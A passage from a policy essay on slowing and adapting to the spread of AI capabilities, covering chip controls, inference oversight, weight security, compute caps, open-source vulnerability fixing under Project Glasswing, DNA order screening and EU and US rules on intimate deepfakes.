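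Over those five and a half to eight years, even 3-fold progress a year would cut the compute needed for today's capabilities by a factor of between 420 and 6,600. Chips sold before then would have no lock, and there would be enough of them to train models like today's. Locks could therefore restrain only the much larger training runs of that time. They would also give whoever issues the licences great power over everyone else. Importing countries have good reason to refuse chips that a foreign government can switch off, and nobody has worked out in detail how several governments could share that control.

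Many of the more modest checks don't need new chips. Scher and Thiergart found that most technical methods for verifying an agreement needed years of development. But they also found that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do the same job, which makes political consent the main obstacle.

### Overseeing large-scale use

Hosting companies can watch how customers use models, refuse requests and close accounts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examined 20 ways to oversee inference and found that major providers already use the technology behind 15 of them, though this doesn't mean that the oversight works. None of the 20 was adequate against a host with the resources of a state, and fine-tuning removes the protections built into the model.

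Oversight of this kind could limit operations that need many agents at once, such as a fraud ring talking to a million people or an attacker probing every company in a country. But the hardware these operations need is also falling. If better algorithms keep making models about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for one science test, a million agents that need over 9,000 H100s today would need about 900 in two years. An operation that grew instead of using less hardware would still be visible.

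Monitoring inference raises bigger privacy problems than monitoring training. A regulator can learn how many chip-hours a company used without learning much about anyone, whereas people's questions to a chatbot can reveal their illnesses, politics and legal troubles. Asking providers to flag unusually large or coordinated use would be reasonable, but reading everyone's conversations would be much harder to justify. Neither would cover people who run downloaded models themselves. Scher and Thiergart therefore think monitoring every copy of a model depends on keeping its weights inside a secure data centre.

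### Keeping the weights

A developer can release a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and keep the weights private. These controls become much less useful once another developer publishes an equally capable model. For hacking, this has recently happened four to seven months after the first closed release. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten that gap further, however careful the original developer was.

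Weights are also hard to guard. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model normally involves keeping many copies on different chips and saving more along the way. If a government ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, nobody could reliably prove to other countries that every copy was gone. Security is still worth paying for, because a thief who steals the weights avoids the whole cost of training and gets a model with none of the host's safeguards.

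American export law no longer has a specific category for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced one in January 2025, but the government never enforced the rule and formally removed most of it, including this category, in November 2026.

Developers also try to stop competitors from distilling their models without permission. They can verify customers' identities, close fraudulent accounts and show only a summary of the model's reasoning. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged under 700 exchanges each. A busy, legitimate customer could easily make that many, so the company has to detect that the accounts are connected.

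Partial success might not help much either. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of the text that Lambert thinks two of the companies behind those accounts obtained, they would still have had 15–40 billion tokens, enough for a substantial fine-tuning dataset. If distillation cuts the compute followers need by a factor of three, even complete success would delay them by only about six months at 10-fold annual progress, or a year at 3-fold. These measures also hurt honest users, because customers and outside researchers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning are less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

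### Whom open weights help

Supporters of open weights argue that releasing a model helps defenders too. A hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company, and no provider can refuse the request or cut off access. Open models are cheap enough for organisations with small budgets. Supporters also object to a few companies deciding who may use the most capable systems.

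Opponents reply that attackers get the same model, with safeguards they can remove, and that nobody can take it back. The disagreement is partly about whether defenders repair what they find. Suppose again that a program has 100 flaws, and that a new model raises the share that either side can find from 50% to 90%. The flaws left for attackers are those that they find and the defender hasn't fixed:

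| Who has the new model | Defender fixes | Attacker finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| This defender only | 90% | 50% | 5 |
| Everyone, and the defender repairs promptly | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| Everyone, but the defender can't keep up with repairs | 50% | 90% | 45 |

An organisation with early access to the model is safest if the developer withholds it from everyone else. An organisation without early access is left with 25 exploitable flaws if the model is withheld. Open release would cut that number to 9 if the organisation repairs its flaws promptly, but raise it to 45 if it doesn't. Many organisations are slow to install security updates, so immediate release would probably hurt more of them than it helped. Giving the maintainers of widely used software access first and releasing the model later is better than either permanent secrecy or immediate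 release.

The defensive argument is much weaker for biology, because vaccines and treatments take far longer to produce than a software update. A developer that finds that its model gives real help with biological weapons therefore has a strong reason not to publish the weights at all.

One developer's restraint doesn't bind the others, and American policy isn't moving towards restraint. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to ban the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,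 and to build up American open models.

Those proposals address dependence on China, which is a legitimate concern, but they would do nothing to prevent misuse. Rules tied to federal contracts wouldn't affect criminals, and more capable American open models would give them more models to choose from.

### Capping training and restricting research

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, takes the most restrictive position. Barnett argues that if governments ever decided AI development had become too dangerous to continue, they would need an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, with AI chips gathered into monitored data centres and every new chip tracked from the factory. States would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or easier to spread across many sites, because such research would let people reach dangerous capabilities without breaking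 the limit.

For now, Barnett recommends only tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report on capabilities and beginning talks with China. The reason to act early is that governments may not be able to undo what happens in the meantime. Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away the option of restraint and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Algorithmic progress is hard to reverse because researchers will still know a published method, whereas a government that finds a hidden cluster can break it up.

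Barnett also argues that without research restrictions, a cap would last no more than a few months. That is only slightly pessimistic for capabilities just above the cap. The treaty proposal that the plan draws on would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 times as much. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, an equally capable model would fit under the cap after nine months. At 3-fold a year, it would take 1.6 years. A capability that took as much compute as Grok 4 would fit after 2.7 years at the faster rate and 5.7 years at the slower one. So even without limits on research, a cap could delay the most demanding capabilities for years.

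These figures hold only if progress would continue at the same speed under a cap, but researchers need compute for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested whether a cap would slow progress. It lists 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original publications how much compute each one took to develop. A quarter took almost none, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in a little over a day.

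About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute used to develop new ideas was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the typical project using a non-negligible amount of compute would need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then begin to slow research.

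The study's weaknesses could bias its results in either direction. It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to check that an idea holds up in large models. It also covers only pre-training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully and look for ideas that they could test with little of it.

A larger problem is that the study counts every idea equally. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to the Transformer and the rebalancing of parameters and data, which help large training runs most. They suggest that growing budgets may explain much of the progress, more than a steady flow of new inventions. Under a cap, people could still have discovered the Transformer, but they would have missed most of its benefit. If training under the cap became only 1.9 times as efficient each year,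 as Forethought estimated for very small runs, it would take 2.7 years instead of nine months before a model as capable as Kimi K2.5 could be trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. That rate probably understates progress for runs a million times larger, and it leaves out much of the gain from better data and distillation.

If much of the delay comes from limiting the size of training runs, restricting research adds less delay than Barnett expects. It also restricts liberty more than anything else in the plan. Half of the cataloged ideas needed no more than one server, so governments would have to watch individuals to stop such work. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Barnett argues that fairly few people can advance the frontier, but acknowledges that they could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and that AI systems able to do the research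 themselves would make such checks far less effective.

The restrictions would also stop work that people want. The same methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train make a useful one cheaper for a university or a small hospital, and Barnett acknowledges in a 2025 study that limits would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks. Barnett also suggests moving small buyers from owning chips to renting them, which would give a few cloud companies even more control over who can do research. Tracking new chips has much smaller drawbacks, and it would help enforce export controls even if governments never agreed to a cap.

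## Using the time before a capability spreads

None of these controls can contain a capability permanently, and six extra months achieve very little if governments don't use the time to prepare. During the critical period, while few people outside the leading developer can use a capability, governments can learn what it does and help to build defences.

### From discovery to defence

Heim and Pilz describe how this could go. A leading developer trains a model and finds that it can do something dangerous. It tests the model, warns the government and invests in defences, perhaps using the same model to build them. By the time smaller developers have an equivalent, the defences already work. Each step depends on somebody having a duty to act:

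| Step | What makes it work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find the capability | Testing for dangerous abilities, including before release | The developer tests too late or too gently |
| Warn the government | A duty to share results, and officials who understand them | The government learns about it from the press |
| Help defenders first | Staged release, starting with people who can fix things | Everyone gets the model on the same day |
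| Build and install defences | Money and staff for those who must do the work | Warnings pile up |
| Notice the first harms | Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Nobody connects separate cases |

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends most of these duties. It also describes reports of large training runs as useful, because they indicate in advance where new capabilities are likely to appear. Compute thresholds work well for this purpose, because the first developer to reach a capability has usually used enough compute to pass them. Small biological design tools are an exception.

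The time that defenders have to spare is

spare time = H + L − (testing + warning + building + installing)

where H is how long the developer has the model before releasing it, and L is how long after release anyone can download an equivalent. For hacking, L has recently been four to seven months, and H was about four months for Anthropic's Fable 5. Suppose that testing takes one month, warning the government and arranging early access another, building the defences three, and installing them three more. If this work starts as soon as training ends, defenders finish with up to three months to spare. If it starts on release day, they finish one to four months late.

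Starting early therefore gains about four months without restricting anyone's research or hardware. Cutting a follower's compute by two-thirds gains about six months, using Ho's central estimate of the rate of progress.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between changing AI and changing the world around it. Export controls, refusals and staged release affect which capabilities exist or who can use them. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given, and reduces the harm they do. Climate policy is divided in the same way, into cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

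They argue that society will need to adapt more as training gets cheaper. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Controlling every developer at that level would soon mean controlling very small ones, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Restrictions on AI also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to students and to scientists working on diseases.

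Their framework divides the path to harm into five stages: the development of a capability, its spread, its use, the initial harm and the eventual impact. Avoidance measures make harmful use harder or less attractive. Defences stop harmful use from succeeding, and remedies limit the damage when it does succeed.

For example, a criminal might imitate a company's finance director on a video call and tell an employee to send money. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million this way in 2024. In this kind of fraud, the initial harm occurs when the payment leaves the company's account, and the impact is what the company and its staff ultimately lose.

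| Stage | Measure | Does it work against a perfect fake? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff contact details harder to find | Partly |
| Avoid | Prosecute fraudsters | Yes, if the police can find them |
| Defend | Run deepfake detection on video calls | No |
| Defend | Call the director back on a known number | Yes |
| Defend | Require a second person to approve large payments | Yes, unless the criminal fools both |
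| Remedy | Ask the banks to freeze and return the money | Yes, if the company notices quickly |
| Remedy | Insure against the loss | Yes |

Most of these measures don't require anyone to tell whether the video is fake, so better video models don't weaken them much. The company can also adopt nearly all of them before this kind of fraud becomes common.

Some invented numbers show how the three kinds of measure combine. The expected loss is

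loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success × (1 − share recovered)

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, each success takes $500,000, and banks recover nothing. The expected loss is $10 million. If avoidance cuts the attempts to 700, the call-back rule cuts the chance of success to 0.5%, and banks recover 40% of the money, the expected loss falls to $1.05 million. But if cheaper AI then lets criminals make ten times as many attempts, it rises to $10.5 million, slightly more than at the start.

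This is why Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, measures whether it works and begins again. They offer their examples of avoidance, defence and remedy as an aid to brainstorming and don't claim to have tested them. They also warn that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm became widely understood.

### Glasswing

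Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, is an attempt to use a critical period this way. By late May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the bottleneck had already shifted from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and fixing them.

Outsiders can follow only the part of the work that covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its Claude models up to 2 November:

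| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix released | 629 |

The stages don't nest neatly, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside review.

A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes. It found 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That is a repair rate of about 4%, compared with 12% on Anthropic's figures. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the rates differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix,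 whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only the entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's total is the better measure of protection, since a fix works even if the maintainers never reply.

On either count, repairs are far behind. In May, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, according to Openwall (2026). Maintainers have therefore released about 100 fixes a month since then. At that pace, fixing the flaws in the remaining 4,458 reports would take almost four years. The comparison is rough because Anthropic later removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Some of the remaining reports will also turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing.

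Still, the timing of the fixes is poor. GLM-5.3, the open model that matched much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, came out around the end of August. On 8 September the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By November that number had risen by only 15, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its total.

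Checking candidate vulnerabilities takes skilled people, and Anthropic doesn't have enough of them. In October it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The new service offers free scans to projects that opt in, but leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still needed a decision. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it was getting so many.

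KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning service and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. It checks each finding and prepares a demonstration of the flaw before contacting anyone. KIberblick is advertising its own method, and easier flaws or more active projects could account for some of the difference. But a maintainer will plausibly act sooner on one well-supported report than on 45 uncertain ones.

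The public figures probably understate what Glasswing has achieved, because they leave out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Those fixes may matter more than the open-source work. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by major organisations surged in June, which suggests that some companies were doing a lot of this work.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The company takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the low number could equally mean that defenders found and fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project.

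### Screening DNA orders

In biology, a better model may not help defenders much, so it makes more sense to intervene where an attacker needs something physical, such as synthetic DNA. Many laboratories order it from specialist companies. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, screening is a form of avoidance because it limits access to a resource the attacker needs.

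Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on how much compute anyone used, so it applies equally whether a customer got the idea from a textbook, a small design tool or a frontier model. But design tools could weaken it by producing dangerous sequences that don't closely resemble known ones.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this possibility in a 2025 study in *Science*. Working only on computers, they used AI to redesign known toxins and found that screening software missed many of the results. Before publishing, they privately told the software's makers and helped them update it. On average, the updated software flagged 97% of the redesigns that seemed most likely to work. Defenders used the critical period as Heim and Pilz recommend, and could do so quickly because only a few suppliers had to change their software.

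Screening protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it. In 2024, the White House issued a framework that would require researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. A condition on federal funding doesn't bind buyers who don't receive it, so a law covering every supplier would protect people better. It would also restrict people's freedom far less than monitoring who studies biology or trains a small model.

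### Intimate deepfakes and labels

On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted a regulation that bans AI systems that create intimate images without consent. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban starts on 2 December. The text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with limited exceptions under national law.

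The EU had noticed that access was the problem. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) refer to the "proliferation" of nudification apps and state that such systems "enable abuse at scale". *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

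The ban covers using such a system for this purpose as well as supplying one. But the AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes purely personal activity, so the ban probably doesn't cover a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate, and national criminal law has to deal with that case. The ban should have more effect on the app the teenager would use, the app stores that promote it, and general image generators with weak safeguards.

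The duty to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text has covered new systems since 2 August and older ones since 2 December, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The mark must be machine-readable, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The EU is relying on a code of practice to settle how providers should mark content, but the Commission can impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. The ban and the extended labelling duty are only days old, so it is too early to judge how either is enforced.

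The United States has concentrated on distribution. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a process for victims to request removal. A platform must now take down an image and copies of it within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of guidance from the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to report platforms that miss the deadline.

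The agency began by sending warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, as the removal duty took effect, urging them to comply. Websites can safely ignore such letters unless penalties follow. A better test will be whether victims get their images removed on time, including from sites with no reputation to protect.

### Are a few months enough?

The Glasswing figures support the objection that the critical period is too short. Moody's found that affected organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers already exploit, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Even if every maintainer released a fix instantly, many computers would therefore remain exposed for much of the four to seven months before an open model catches up.

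The benefit of extra time is proportional to how fast people can fix flaws. At 100 fixes a month, an extra six months allows 600 more fixes, or about an eighth of the open-source backlog. Doubling the number of people who can check and repair flaws would add the same 600 in six months without delaying the capability's spread any further, and would keep helping afterwards. Governments that pay for compute controls to gain time should therefore also pay maintainers to fix flaws during it. Fixing the most widely used software first would also make better use of the time available.

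Legislation is slower still. The EU's ban took effect seven years after DeepNude appeared in 2019. Most of that delay came before legislators had decided to act, since the ban applied less than six months after the European Parliament voted for the final text in June 2026. Legislators could avoid some of the delay by giving regulators general powers in advance, as the EU has by letting them designate dangerous models. Governments can also pay for defences before a capability arrives. Bernardi and colleagues cite the AI Cyber Challenge, through which two American research agencies funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI could find flaws easily.

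A drawback of early access is that the developer decides which defenders get it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic has since widened access, merging Glasswing and another programme into three tiers. Even with wider access, a small hospital still needs someone to install the fixes.

### What happens when people alter the model

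Labels and watermarks are much weaker against someone who controls the model. A person running an open-weight image generator can remove the code that adds the mark, or use an older model that never had it. People can also alter the traces of generation that detection tools look for. Efficiency improvements make this problem worse because they let better generators run on home computers.

Marks still help identify the many images that come from ordinary services and honest users, and help trace how people use those services. But a missing mark doesn't show whether an image is real, and people who expect fakes to be marked may trust an unmarked fake more than before.

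Marking genuine content avoids part of this difficulty. In a method called content provenance, a camera can sign a photograph when it is taken, and editing software can record later changes. Removing the signature from a real photograph only makes it look less trustworthy, so a forger gains nothing from it. The method suits news organisations and official statements, where the audience can learn to expect a signature. It does very little for victims of sexual deepfakes, which do harm without deceiving anyone. It may also lead people to dismiss genuine but unsigned evidence, such as a witness's video of police violence.

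The EU's ban has a related weakness because it doesn't cover a general model if users can produce the banned images only after significant technical changes. Anyone who makes those changes and publishes the result so that people can produce such images breaks the law, but may be anonymous or live outside Europe. The ban can still remove easy-to-use apps, which matters because many offenders have little skill or persistence.

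### Acting before or after the harm

Laws against harmful use seem to take effect too late to prevent the harm. A platform can obey the law by removing a fake nude within 48 hours, but the victim's whole school may have seen it on the first morning. Prosecution happens even later, and sometimes not at all.

Bernardi and colleagues reply that although punishment follows the harm, the threat of it can deter people beforehand, so criminal law belongs partly under avoidance. Deterrence works best on people who are easy to identify and have something to lose, such as a fellow pupil or an app company, and badly on an organised gang abroad. Fast removal also limits the impact, because each copy that stays online can reach new people. For a harm that nobody can undo, such as the release of a pathogen, neither deterrence nor removal is enough, and prevention has to rely more on controls on DNA and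 dangerous models.

Governments can act earlier by regulating tools and services rather than waiting to pursue individual offenders. In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on whether to change its rule on impersonation scams, or take other action, to address advertising practices that may help such scams spread. Rules on such practices could stop a fraud from reaching its victims, whatever model the criminal used.

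Earlier action also makes it easier to ban too much. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026) strongly dislikes such apps but argues that the law is so broad it is clearly unconstitutional. The EU's version is narrower because it exempts providers that have adequate safeguards, as well as edits that don't expose more of someone's body. It is also easier to defend, because the maker of a general image editor can comply without withdrawing the product.
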